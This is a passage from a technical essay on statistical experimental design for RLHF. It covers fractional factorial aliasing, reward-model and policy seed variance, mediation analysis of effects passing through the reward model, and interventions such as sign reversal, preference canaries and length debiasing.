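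Another common approach is to assume that all the interactions are zero and treat their estimates as noise. For the overall average, this gives a margin of error of ±0.35 points. The effects of data and prompts clearly exceed it, and the effect of size (0.375) barely does. The margins for GSM8K and coding are 2.3 and 2.1 points, and only the effect of data exceeds them. However, a factorial experiment is supposed to find interactions, and this method assumes there are none.

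The GSM8K scores are also less precise than they look. They are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had only 200 questions. Sampling that few questions would give a score near 53% a standard error of about 3.5 points, although part of this error cancels in comparisons between policies because they all answered the same questions.

The experiment has eight policies but apparently only four reward models, each used with both sets of prompts. A reward model that turned out badly by chance would lower the scores of both its policies. Let $\sigma_R^2$ be the variance in outcome from retraining a reward model on the same data, and $\sigma^2$ the variance from rerunning the policy. The estimated effects of size and data have a variance of $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma^2/2$. The estimated effect of prompts has a variance of only $\sigma^2/2$, because both sets of prompts share the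 same reward models. Yates called this a split-plot design. In an oat trial that assigned varieties to whole plots and nitrogen doses to parts of them, the error variance was 3.4 times as large for varieties as for nitrogen.

Repeating all eight cells would reduce the noise but leave two confounds. The effect of size would still include the effect of the lower β in the 70B runs. The effect of data would still combine the source of the preference pairs with their number and with the length of reward model training, because each reward model trained for one epoch and the mixture has 259,851 pairs while UltraFeedback has 60,908.

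### Half the runs, and what they cost in information

A full design with five two-level factors needs 32 runs, while a half fraction needs only 16 but introduces aliasing in a controlled way. The factors here are the reward model (A), the policy's base model (B), the optimizer (C), the KL coefficient (D) and the policy prompts (E). With each factor's levels coded + or −, the experimenter writes out all 16 combinations of the first four factors and multiplies their signs to set the fifth, so that E = ABCD. The table shows which prompts each run gets.

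| | RLOO, low β | RLOO, high β | GRPO, low β | GRPO, high β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1, old base | Broad | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |
| Reward model 1, new base | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Narrow |
| Reward model 2, old base | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Narrow |
| Reward model 2, new base | Broad | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |

Any column of signs multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of E = ABCD by E therefore gives the defining relation, I = ABCDE. To find what an effect is aliased with, one multiplies it by ABCDE and cancels any letter that appears twice:

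$$\begin{aligned}
&A = BCDE,\quad B = ACDE,\quad C = ABDE,\quad D = ABCE,\quad E = ABCD\\
&AB = CDE,\quad AC = BDE,\quad AD = BCE,\quad AE = BCD,\quad BC = ADE\\
&BD = ACE,\quad BE = ACD,\quad CD = ABE,\quad CE = ABD,\quad DE = ABC
\end{aligned}$$

Each main effect is aliased with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction with a three-factor one. Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, show what an aliased estimate means in terms of potential outcomes. On average, the estimate for the reward model equals

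$$\tau_A + \tau_{BCDE}$$

so it is unbiased only if the four-factor interaction is zero.

The choice of fraction determines which effects can be separated. *Fractional factorial designs*, an online textbook chapter, works through another design with five factors and 16 runs, in which I = BCDE, so the two-factor interaction BC is aliased with DE. With the factors above, an interaction between base model and optimizer would be indistinguishable from one between KL coefficient and prompts. This design needs as many runs as the first but gives less information about two-factor interactions. Statisticians measure this difference by resolution, the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation, which is five for the first design and four for the second.

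Fractional factorial designs assume that main effects and two-factor interactions are usually larger than interactions among many factors (the effect hierarchy principle). The GSM8K results give some reason to doubt this, because the three-factor interaction (+1.0) is nearly as large in magnitude as the largest two-factor interaction (−1.25), though both could be noise.

Suppose that Ivison and colleagues had run only half of their eight cells, choosing the prompts by multiplying the signs for size and data. Their GSM8K scores would have been 54.5, 51.0, 58.0 and 52.0. The estimated effect of mixed prompts would have been

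$$\frac{54.5+52.0}{2} - \frac{51.0+58.0}{2} = -1.25$$

The full design estimates the effect of prompts as zero. The half fraction's estimate of −1.25 comes entirely from the interaction between size and data, which this fraction cannot separate from the effect of prompts. Half fractions are therefore risky when there are only three factors.

Unplanned gaps, such as a crashed run, also create aliasing. Pashley and Bind describe several ways to estimate a main effect from the remaining cells. If the run with the 70B mixture reward model and UltraFeedback prompts had failed, one method would average the effect of size over the three remaining pairs of cells, which gives +2.8 on GSM8K. Another would use only the four cells that alias size with the three-factor interaction, which gives +3.25. The effect hierarchy principle favors the second method, but the first comes closer to the full design's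 estimate of +2.25 because the three-factor interaction is large. If a run fails because the policy collapsed, the collapse is itself an outcome, and treating the cell as missing would hide it.

Pashley and Bind developed these methods for observational data, in which some combinations of treatments may never occur. Some combinations are also missing among released language models. One could select models that together resemble a fractional experiment, but the comparison would still assume that the teams that trained them don't differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

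### Reward model seeds and policy seeds

UltraFeedback and the mixture are fixed levels because the experimenter wants to know about those two datasets in particular. The random seeds matter only as a sample of all the seeds the experimenter could have used. Statisticians call such a factor a random effect and estimate how much variance it causes.

An RLHF pipeline with a learned reward model has at least two such sources of chance, the seed for training the reward model and the seed for training the policy. Huang and colleagues changed both at once, which left their failed runs hard to explain. A crossed design trains a policy with every pairing of the two:

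$$Y_{ij} = \mu + R_i + S_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $R_i$ the shift due to reward model seed $i$, $S_j$ the shift due to policy seed $j$, and $e_{ij}$ everything else, including any interaction between the two. An invented example has three seeds of each kind:

| | Policy seed 1 | Policy seed 2 | Policy seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model seed 1 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 61 |
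| Reward model seed 2 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| Reward model seed 3 | 58 | 57 | 59 | 58 |

With $J$ policy seeds, the estimated variance due to the reward model seed is

$$\hat\sigma_R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{MS}_R - \mathrm{MS}_e}{J}$$

$\mathrm{MS}_R$ is $J$ times the variance of the row averages, and $\mathrm{MS}_e$ is the residual variance after removing row and column averages. In the example they are 27 and 0.83, so $\hat\sigma_R^2$ is 8.7. The estimated variance from the policy seed is 0.17. The reward model seed therefore accounts for about 90% of the total variance ($8.7 + 0.17 + 0.83 = 9.7$).

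The average score over $I$ reward model seeds and $J$ policy seeds has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJ}$$

The average score of nine policies would have a standard deviation of 3.0 points if they were all trained with one reward model, and 1.7 points if they were trained with three. A team that repeats only the policy training can therefore report a small error bar and still be wrong about the method if its one reward model is unusually good or bad.

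Runs with the same seed soon diverge under different reward models, so using new policy seeds for each reward model may work about as well as reusing the same seeds across reward models.

### Five reward functions crossed with five training seeds

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossed experiment of this kind, though not on RLHF. A language model wrote the reward functions as short Python programs. The policies were small networks, not language models, and they learned with PPO to move through grid worlds or control simulated robots. For each of four tasks, the team ran every combination of five reward functions and five training seeds, which made 25 runs per task. The table gives the estimated share of variance from each source, with 95% intervals.

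| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door) | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor (a harder search for a key) | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

Only the DoorKey result is reasonably clear, with the reward function accounting for most of the variance. For the other three tasks, the intervals are so wide that almost any ranking of the sources is possible. With only five draws from a normal distribution, the true variance could be anywhere from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. There was also only one run per cell, so the residual, which is half of the variance on KeyCorridor, may come from training seeds that suit some reward functions and not others, or from ordinary noise.

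Wang and colleagues had first tried a method that needed fewer training runs. They fixed one reward function and varied the training seed, then fixed one training seed and varied the reward function. By this method, training seeds accounted for 276% and 440% of the total variance on the two robot tasks, compared with 23% and 30% in the crossed design. Impossible shares above 100% can arise because the method measures the effect of the training seed with a single reward function, which may happen to make training unusually erratic. Measuring one factor at a time can therefore give misleading variances as well as misleading averages.

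The five reward functions for each task came from the same language model and the same kind of prompt. The closest equivalent in RLHF is a set of reward models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The DoorKey result suggests that this source of variance can be large enough to measure separately, but it gives no estimate of how large this variance is for language models.

### Sampling settings instead of filling a grid

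An experiment with two levels per factor can't detect a curved effect. Gold reward often rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, so a low and a high KL coefficient β could give the same gold reward on either side of a peak. The main effect of β would then be zero even though β strongly affects gold reward. Detecting the peak takes at least three levels, but a full grid soon becomes too large as levels are added. Five factors with five levels each have 3,125 cells.

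An alternative is to draw settings at random, train one policy for each draw and fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the settings. Researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning have run large studies of this type on simulated robots, where small networks make thousands of runs affordable. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) then splits the predicted outcome $f$ into parts that depend on one setting, on two, and so on:

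$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \cdots$$

Here $f_0$ is the overall average, and $f_j(x_j)$ is how far the average moves from $f_0$ when factor $j$ is fixed at $x_j$ and all other factors vary. If the factors vary independently, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance, so each part has a share of the total. In a two-level factorial, an effect's share is its square divided by the sum of all the squared effects. For the eight GSM8K scores, reward data accounts for 70% of the variance, reward model size for 20%, and the interactions together for 11%.

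A share has no sign, so the 70% doesn't show that the mixture made the scores worse. A share also depends on the range of settings in the study. If a 1B reward model replaced the 13B one and did much worse, the share due to size would rise and the share due to data would probably fall, even if the effect of the data stayed the same. When settings are drawn at random, the shares describe the fitted model and are only as accurate as its predictions. Inaccurate predictions are a particular problem for interactions, because few runs cover any one combination of settings.

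## How much of an effect passes through the reward model?

A factorial experiment varies the policy's base model and the reward model separately, but in an ordinary pipeline, changing the base model usually means changing the reward model too. If the finished policy improves, some of the gain may come from its better starting point and some from the reward model's better scores. The reward model is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause (here, the change of base model) affects the outcome. Mediation analysis splits the total effect of the cause into an indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, and a direct effect, which does not.

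The base model affects the reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same small dataset to train reward models from different base models and found that their performance varied a lot. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, Malik and colleagues found that reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged math better than those based on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. But we can't tell from either finding how much of the difference carries over to a policy trained with these reward models.

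### Direct and indirect effects

Let $Y(b,r)$ be the outcome of a run in which the policy starts from base model $b$ and trains against reward model $r$. Let $R(b)$ be the reward model that the laboratory builds from $b$. Replacing $b$ with $b'$ throughout the pipeline has a total effect, averaged over random seeds, of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(b',R(b'))-Y(b,R(b))\big]$$

The partial effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
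\text{controlled direct effect at } r &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(b',r)-Y(b,r)\big]\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(b',R(b))-Y(b,R(b))\big]\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(b',R(b'))-Y(b',R(b))\big]
\end{aligned}$$

To measure the controlled direct effect, the experimenter uses the same reward model with both policies, and the result may depend on which reward model they choose. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the policy's base while keeping the reward model that the old base would have produced. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only the reward model while keeping the new policy base. The two natural effects always add up to the total effect.

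Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992, under the name "pure direct effect". Pearl explains how it differs from the controlled direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). In his example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug. Similarly, a new base model could be useless with the old reward model but very useful with a better one.

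There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect path, but no value of the mediator blocks the direct one.

### The outcome that human studies cannot observe

Both natural effects contain the term $Y(b',R(b))$, the outcome under one treatment with the mediator as it would have been under the other. In human studies, this term is the main obstacle to estimating these effects. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give the example of a trial in which quitting smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. To find the part of the benefit that doesn't involve blood pressure, researchers would need to know how often people would have heart attacks if they kept smoking but had the blood pressure that quitting would have given them. Measuring that blood pressure requires a person to quit,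 so researchers can't also observe what would have happened if the same person had kept smoking. Robins and colleagues call such an outcome a cross-world counterfactual.

Researchers can estimate the missing term from ordinary data only under strong assumptions. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list four:

| Assumption | Meaning | In RLHF |
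|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A mediator value has the same effect whether it arose naturally or an experimenter set it | Needs care |
| Positivity | Every mediator value can occur under either treatment | The experimenter creates the missing combinations |
| Single-world ignorability | No unmeasured factor influences both treatment and mediator, treatment and outcome, or mediator and outcome | The experimenter assigns both base models |
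| Cross-world independence | A person's outcome under one treatment, at a given mediator value, is unrelated to the mediator value that person would have under the other treatment | Separate random seeds for the reward model and the policy |

If all four hold, and leaving out background variables, the missing term equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(b',R(b))\big] = \sum_r \mathbb{E}[Y\mid b',r]\;P(r\mid b)$$

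Published language models violate positivity if every team builds its reward model from its own base model, so the formula doesn't work for them.

Cross-world independence is the most disputed of the four. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), randomization can't enforce it and no data can refute it. Robins and colleagues give an example of how it can fail unnoticed. Participants in a drug trial have access to a clinic that treats side effects, while people outside the trial can buy the drug but have no clinic. People who tend to seek medical care are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and to use the clinic inside it. This tendency links the drug use a person would choose outside the trial to the outcome they would have inside it. Even randomly assigning both trial membership and the drug would not reveal the link.

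### From human crossover trials to copied checkpoints

Social scientists have looked for experiments that need fewer assumptions. In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) start from the usual design, which randomizes only the treatment. With a yes-or-no mediator and outcome, and no further assumptions, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so the experiment can't establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

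In the parallel design of Imai and colleagues, researchers randomly assign both the treatment and the mediator in a second group of people. This measures controlled direct effects, but it yields the indirect effect only if treatment and mediator don't interact for any individual. Interactions that average to zero across the population can still make the estimate wrong. In one such population, constructed by Imai and colleagues, the method gives an indirect effect of 0 although the true value is 1.

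The crossover design comes closer to measuring the missing term. Each person first receives one treatment, and the researchers record the mediator. The person then receives the other treatment while the researchers hold the mediator at its recorded value. The second round produces the missing outcome if the first round had no lasting effect and holding the mediator fixed has no effect of its own. Both conditions are hard to meet with people, who remember the first round and may notice the manipulation.

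Some experiments avoid the problem because the thing they manipulate can be copied. In a hiring study that Imai and colleagues discuss, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés with either typically white or typically African American names. They could change the name without changing the qualifications.

A laboratory can also copy a model checkpoint. It can train a reward model from base model A, save it, and use it to train a policy that starts from base model B. Nothing carries over from earlier runs, because the policy starts from an unchanged copy of B. In RLHF, one more training run therefore produces the outcome that human studies can never observe.

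Robins and colleagues analyze mediation by splitting the treatment into components, an approach that fits this experiment well. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Smokers who switched to nicotine-free cigarettes would then show the missing outcome without anyone having to manipulate their blood pressure. "Moving to a new base model" also combines two decisions, which base to use for the policy and which to use for the reward model. Most teams make these decisions together, but they don't have to.

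### A worked example of the swap

The following scores are invented. Each cell is the average result of RLHF with one combination of bases.

| | Reward model from old base | Reward model from new base |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from old base | 50 | 53 |
| Policy from new base | 56 | 64 |

Changing both bases raises the score from 50 to 64, a total effect of 14 points. There are two ways to split it:

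| Order of changes | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Share through the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy base, then reward model base | 56 − 50 = 6 | 64 − 56 = 8 | 57% |
| Reward model base, then policy base | 64 − 53 = 11 | 53 − 50 = 3 | 21% |

The 6 and the 8 are the natural direct and indirect effects as defined above. The 11 and the 3 are also natural effects, but they use the other base model as the reference point.

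The splits differ because of an interaction. The new reward model adds 3 points to a policy from the old base and 8 points to one from the new base, so the interaction is

$$64-56-53+50 = 5$$

The interaction is 5 points (or 2.5 in the halved convention used for factorial effects). These points appear only when both bases are new. The 6/8 split counts them as indirect, and the 11/3 split counts them as direct. Nabi and Benkeser note that the two splits agree only when there is no interaction on the scale of the outcome.

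A factorial analysis averages the two splits, which gives main effects of 8.5 for the policy base and 5.5 for the reward model base. Another option is to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way decomposition by VanderWeele, which in this example gives 6 points for the policy base alone, 3 for the reward model base alone and 5 for "mediated interaction". The fourth part is zero if the old reward model is the reference. Reporting the interaction separately avoids having to decide how to divide the 5 points between the two bases.

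The right way to split the improvement between the reward model and other causes depends on the decision a team faces. A team that has already moved its policy to the new base should expect to gain 8 points from rebuilding the reward model. If a team must keep its old policy but could borrow the new reward model, it should expect to gain 3. The percentage of the improvement that came from the reward model therefore has no single value here, even when all four scores are known exactly.

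The four cells also don't show what causes the interaction. Policies might learn better from reward models of their own lineage, or the stronger policy might produce more good responses for the better reward model to recognize.

### Averaging over reward models

So far $R(b)$ has stood for one reward model, but training twice on the same data gives two different ones. The cell with a new policy base and an old reward model base should therefore be an average over the reward models that the old base could have produced. With $p$ for the policy's base, $q$ for the reward model's base and $F_q$ for the distribution of reward models trained from $q$,

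$$\bar Y(p,q) = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim F_q}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y(p,r)]\big]$$

Effects calculated from such averages are called interventional effects. A natural effect gives the mediator the value that the same person would have had under the other treatment, whereas an interventional effect draws it at random from the values that people would have had under that treatment (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). This removes the need for cross-world independence, but the result no longer describes what happens within each individual. Nabi and Benkeser add that hardly any doctor would assign a patient's mediator at random. That objection has little force in RLHF, because drawing at random from $F_q$ only requires training another reward model with a new seed.

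The direct effect is easier to measure than the indirect one. Suppose a laboratory trains $I$ reward models from each base and uses each to train one policy from each base. As in a split-plot design, the direct effect compares policies that share the same reward models, while the indirect effect compares policies trained with different ones. If a reward model's luck affects both policies equally, the standard errors are

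$$\text{direct: } \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{I}}, \qquad \text{indirect: } \sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma_R^2+\sigma^2)}{I}}$$

In the earlier invented example with three seeds of each kind, the variance from retraining the reward model ($\sigma_R^2$) was about 8.7 and the variance from rerunning the policy ($\sigma^2$) was about 1.0. With three reward models per base, the standard error would then be 0.8 points for the direct effect and 2.5 for the indirect effect. An indirect effect of 8 points would be distinguishable from zero, but one of 3 points would not.

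Random draws also create a small mismatch with ordinary practice. In many pipelines, the policy and the reward model start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. If the experimenter repeats the fine-tuning for each reward model, the two no longer share the random variation of a single fine-tuning run. The interventional effects then add up to the total effect for independently trained pairs, which could differ from the total effect in the usual pipeline.

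### What a swap has to hold fixed

Consistency needs more attention in RLHF than the other three assumptions. A borrowed reward model should influence the policy only through its scores, but several practical details can prevent this.

Models from different families split text into different tokens. Malik and colleagues restricted their PPO runs to reward models with the policy's tokenizer because using a different one is complicated to implement. It is possible, though, and *PoEM* (2026), which uses existing policies to predict the results of reinforcement learning, includes policies trained on reward models with both Qwen and Llama bases. Scores from different reward models may also differ in scale, which changes the strength of the KL penalty unless the experimenter rescales them.

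PPO's value function often starts as a copy of the reward model, which gives the reward model a second way to affect the policy. This second effect may be small. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that the value function's starting point affected numerical stability early in training but had no significant effect on convergence. Methods without a value function, such as RLOO and GRPO, don't have this second effect.

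The source of the preference data is a harder problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the initial policy writes both responses in each pair. In this pipeline, changing the policy's base also changes the responses, the labels and the reward model, even if the reward model's own base stays the same. There are two sensible ways to measure the indirect effect. Using one fixed dataset for all the reward models limits it to the effect of the reward model's own starting point, while collecting fresh data for each base also includes the effect of the change in data.

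### Preference data as the cause

The same reasoning applies when the cause is a new preference dataset instead of a new base model. The labels reach a PPO policy only through the reward model, so the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect equals the total effect.

A preference dataset's whole effect passes through the reward model only if the dataset influences nothing else in training. Some of the effect bypasses the reward model if the team also fine-tunes the initial policy on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues sometimes did. The same is true if the policy prompts come from that dataset, as in the comparison of five datasets by Ivison and colleagues, or if the team adjusts β or the length of training to suit the data. A swap can separate these routes, for example by fine-tuning the policy on one dataset and training the reward model on another.

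Ivison and colleagues' ranking lists preference data and the reward model separately. Under PPO, preference data affects the outcome through the reward model, so adding the two effects together would count the same points twice.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted the preference pairs in a public dataset into robust, non-robust and ambiguous ones, trained reward models on different subsets, and then trained policies with them. A reward model trained on the robust pairs could produce better policies than one trained on the full dataset. If the rest of the run was the same, all of that difference passed through the reward model.

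*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a longer causal chain that starts with raters' working conditions. Raters who spend long periods on distressing material might begin to prefer different answers, and their labels would pass this shift on to the reward model and then to the policy. Unlike random lapses, which would mostly average out over many labels, a lasting shift in one direction would remain. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it, but does not yet report a measured effect.

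DPO has no separate reward model to swap. Its implied reward comes from the policy, so nobody can hold one fixed while changing the other. Subtracting DPO's result from PPO's on the same data doesn't give the indirect effect either, because the algorithms differ in other ways. In the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, the reward models chose the pairs for DPO, so their effect passed through the preference data.

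In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how well the same preference data work for training a policy and for training a reward model. They built nine datasets from one set of prompts, each with a different method of choosing which two responses to compare, and included the original UltraFeedback data as a tenth. On each dataset they trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model, both starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table shows gains over the starting model for six of the ten datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

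| How the pairs were chosen | DPO policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen: a large Qwen model's response against a small one's | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS: large predicted gap in quality, with random sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin: best against worst according to a judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
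| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |

Of the ten datasets, DeltaQwen gave the best DPO policy and the worst reward model. The correlation between policy gains and reward model gains is −0.08 across all ten datasets, but 0.75 without DeltaQwen, so data that help one use usually help the other. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the exception to a lack of variety, since every pair in DeltaQwen comes from the same two models. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to recognize the larger model's style instead of quality.

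These tests measure how data affects a reward model and how data affects a policy trained without one. They don't measure how a reward model affects the policy trained with it. A PPO run with the DeltaQwen reward model would test this, but the result is hard to guess because benchmark scores predict PPO results poorly.

### Mediation studies so far

No published study appears to have split the effect of an RLHF change into a direct part and a part that passes through the reward model. Researchers have mostly used mediation analysis on language models to study the components inside a trained network. In activation patching, they run the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, then copy one component's activations from the normal run into the corrupted run and measure how much this restores the original answer. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes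 this method as a standard tool.

*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) is the closest analysis of training. It studies models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Training only in the direct mode improves direct answers, and Liu and Honavar asked how much of that gain comes from reactivating reasoning the model could already do. Their mediator is the position of the model's internal activations along a line from direct mode to reasoning mode. Like the reward model swap, their design has four cells, which combine the old or new weights with the old or new position.

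Pushing nine improved checkpoints back to the old position removed 42% to 79% of their gains in accuracy on competition math. The lost accuracy corresponds to 64 − 56 in the invented example, which is the indirect effect with the new weights in place. Similar pushes in a random direction had almost no effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

Liu and Honavar also pushed the untrained models' activations toward reasoning mode and recovered 92% to 110% of the best checkpoint's gain. These pushes differed in size from the shift caused by training, so the figure isn't the matching indirect effect for the old weights. For the two Qwen models, the best push was twice the distance between the modes, while GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B's activations by only about two thirds of that distance. The experiment therefore shows that the mediator can produce gains of this size, but not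 how much the shift from training would have produced by itself.

Other work uses causal ideas for different purposes. *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis* (Herlau and Larsen, 2022) trained an agent in a grid world to maximize a natural indirect effect, which helped it discover useful intermediate goals such as opening a door. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the features that should affect a reward from those that shouldn't. The paper's comparisons of finished policies measure the total effect of using a different reward model.

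Some experiments contain parts of a swap design. The PoEM experiments include five reward models, each with its own trained policy, that were built on Qwen and Llama bases of different sizes but trained on the same preference data. For responses to the same prompt, the best of the five explained 84% of the variation in the scores of a related 8-billion-parameter reward model. The best of nine reward models from other groups explained 43%. This suggests that sharing preference data makes reward models similar even when their bases differ, though the five also share a developer and a training recipe.

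*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) crossed reward models with policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The Llama policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to between 41.2 and 72.3, depending on the reward model. Like the crossed experiment by Razin and colleagues, this design can estimate controlled direct effects because several policies train against the same reward model. Estimating an indirect effect would also require the reward models that each policy's base model would have produced under a common recipe, but the ones used here come from different developers and differ in size and training data.

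## Can an outcome be traced to one property of the reward model?

As the comparisons of public reward models showed, swapping one reward model for another measures the effect of the whole model rather than any single property. Accuracy, score spread, a preference for long answers and calibration (how well predicted preference probabilities match actual preference rates) all come from the same weights, and a new training recipe usually changes them together.

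To isolate one property, an experimenter has to change it and leave the others alone. The available interventions do this only partly.

| Intervention | Property it targets | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Flip some of the training labels | Accuracy | Shrinks the gaps between scores; adds random errors only |
| Multiply all scores by a constant | Spread | Calibration; strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty |
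| Reverse the sign of the scores | Direction | Reverses every bias along with the useful signal |
| Add biased examples to the preference data | One chosen preference | May raise or lower all scores on the affected prompts |
| Remove a length component | Length bias | Moves errors from some pairs to others; may change the spread |

Rescaling the rewards comes closest to changing only one property of the reward model, since it keeps every ranking. Razin and colleagues used rescaling to build their perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model. But under GRPO with the KL penalty in the loss, group normalization cancels the rescaling.

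### Reversing the sign

Reversing the sign of a score $r$ keeps its variance the same under every policy but turns an accuracy of 70% into 30%. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used this reversal as a control in a study of agents learning the board game Connect Four. All agents received a reward for the result of the game. Some also received a score for each move from a hand-written rule, with the sign either kept or reversed. The table shows wins out of 60 games for each training seed.

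| Reward during training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the game only | 38 | 27 | 38 | 57.2% |
| Result plus move scores | 30 | 27 | 27 | 46.7% |
| Result plus reversed move scores | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.8% |

Reversing the move scores lowered performance by 44 percentage points, so the agents were very sensitive to them. But agents with the original move scores did no better than agents without any. Someone who saw only the last two rows might credit the move scores with most of the agents' skill. It is unclear whether the original move scores did harm. Agents with them did 10.6 points worse than those in the first row, but with three seeds the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −34 to +13.

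If a policy gets worse when trained with a reward model fit to flipped labels, that shows that PPO optimizes the reward it is given, but not that the original reward model improves the policy.

### Injecting a preference and looking for it in the policy

Researchers can also give the reward model a preference it wouldn't otherwise have and check whether the policy acquires it. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, did this to test whether outsiders could detect that a company had trained on users' private documents. They put a rare marker in about 1% of the documents and biased the feedback on those examples toward answers containing an odd pattern, such as a random string of capital letters. They also adjusted the feedback so documents with and without the marker earned about the same reward on average.

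They then measured the preference in the reward model as the extra score an answer with the pattern received when the marker was in the document. In the policy, they measured it as the rise in the pattern's log-probability when the marker was present.

| Dataset | Reward model | Policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA (questions about documents) | 0.48 | 0.08 | 16.7% |
| QMSum (meeting summaries) | 0.53 | 0.12 | 22.6% |

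Chen, Yuan and Kairouz conclude that reinforcement learning passes on only 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference. The direction of the finding is believable, but the percentages have no clear meaning because they divide a quantity in nats by one in points of reward. Doubling both β and every reward score would halve the percentages without changing the ideal policy.

They suggest that the loss is consistent with the KL penalty, but the penalty alone can't account for it. In the ideal policy, the reward shifts a response's log-probability by the score divided by β, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. With the study's PPO β of 0.01, a reward difference of 0.48 therefore corresponds to a difference of 48 nats in log-probability. The 0.08-nat rise makes the pattern only about 8% more likely, so the policies evidently stopped far short of the ideal one, probably because they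 trained for a single epoch and rarely wrote the pattern. Part of the 0.48 may also be unusable in training, because it compares the same answer across two documents, while a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt.

The team trained 100 policies per dataset, half with the documents and half without, which is an unusual strength of the experiment. The test caught 67% of the policies trained with the documents on RepliQA and 60% on QMSum, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of those trained without them. The same injected preference therefore left a clear trace in only some runs. The trace nearly disappeared when only 0.1% of examples carried the marker. The difference between PPO and GRPO was not statistically significant.

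But the two groups of policies differ in more than the reward model. One group had documents in both reward model training and policy training, and the other had them in neither. Measuring the effect of the injected preference alone would require keeping the documents in the policy prompts and swapping only the reward model.

### Removing the length component

Removing an existing bias is harder than adding a new one, because the reward model may use the same internal features for the bias and for quality. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict the preference labels, and an extra loss separates them:

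$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response and $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch. Minimizing this term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's correlation with length toward one. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same features. The policy then trains on only the quality score.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
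|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

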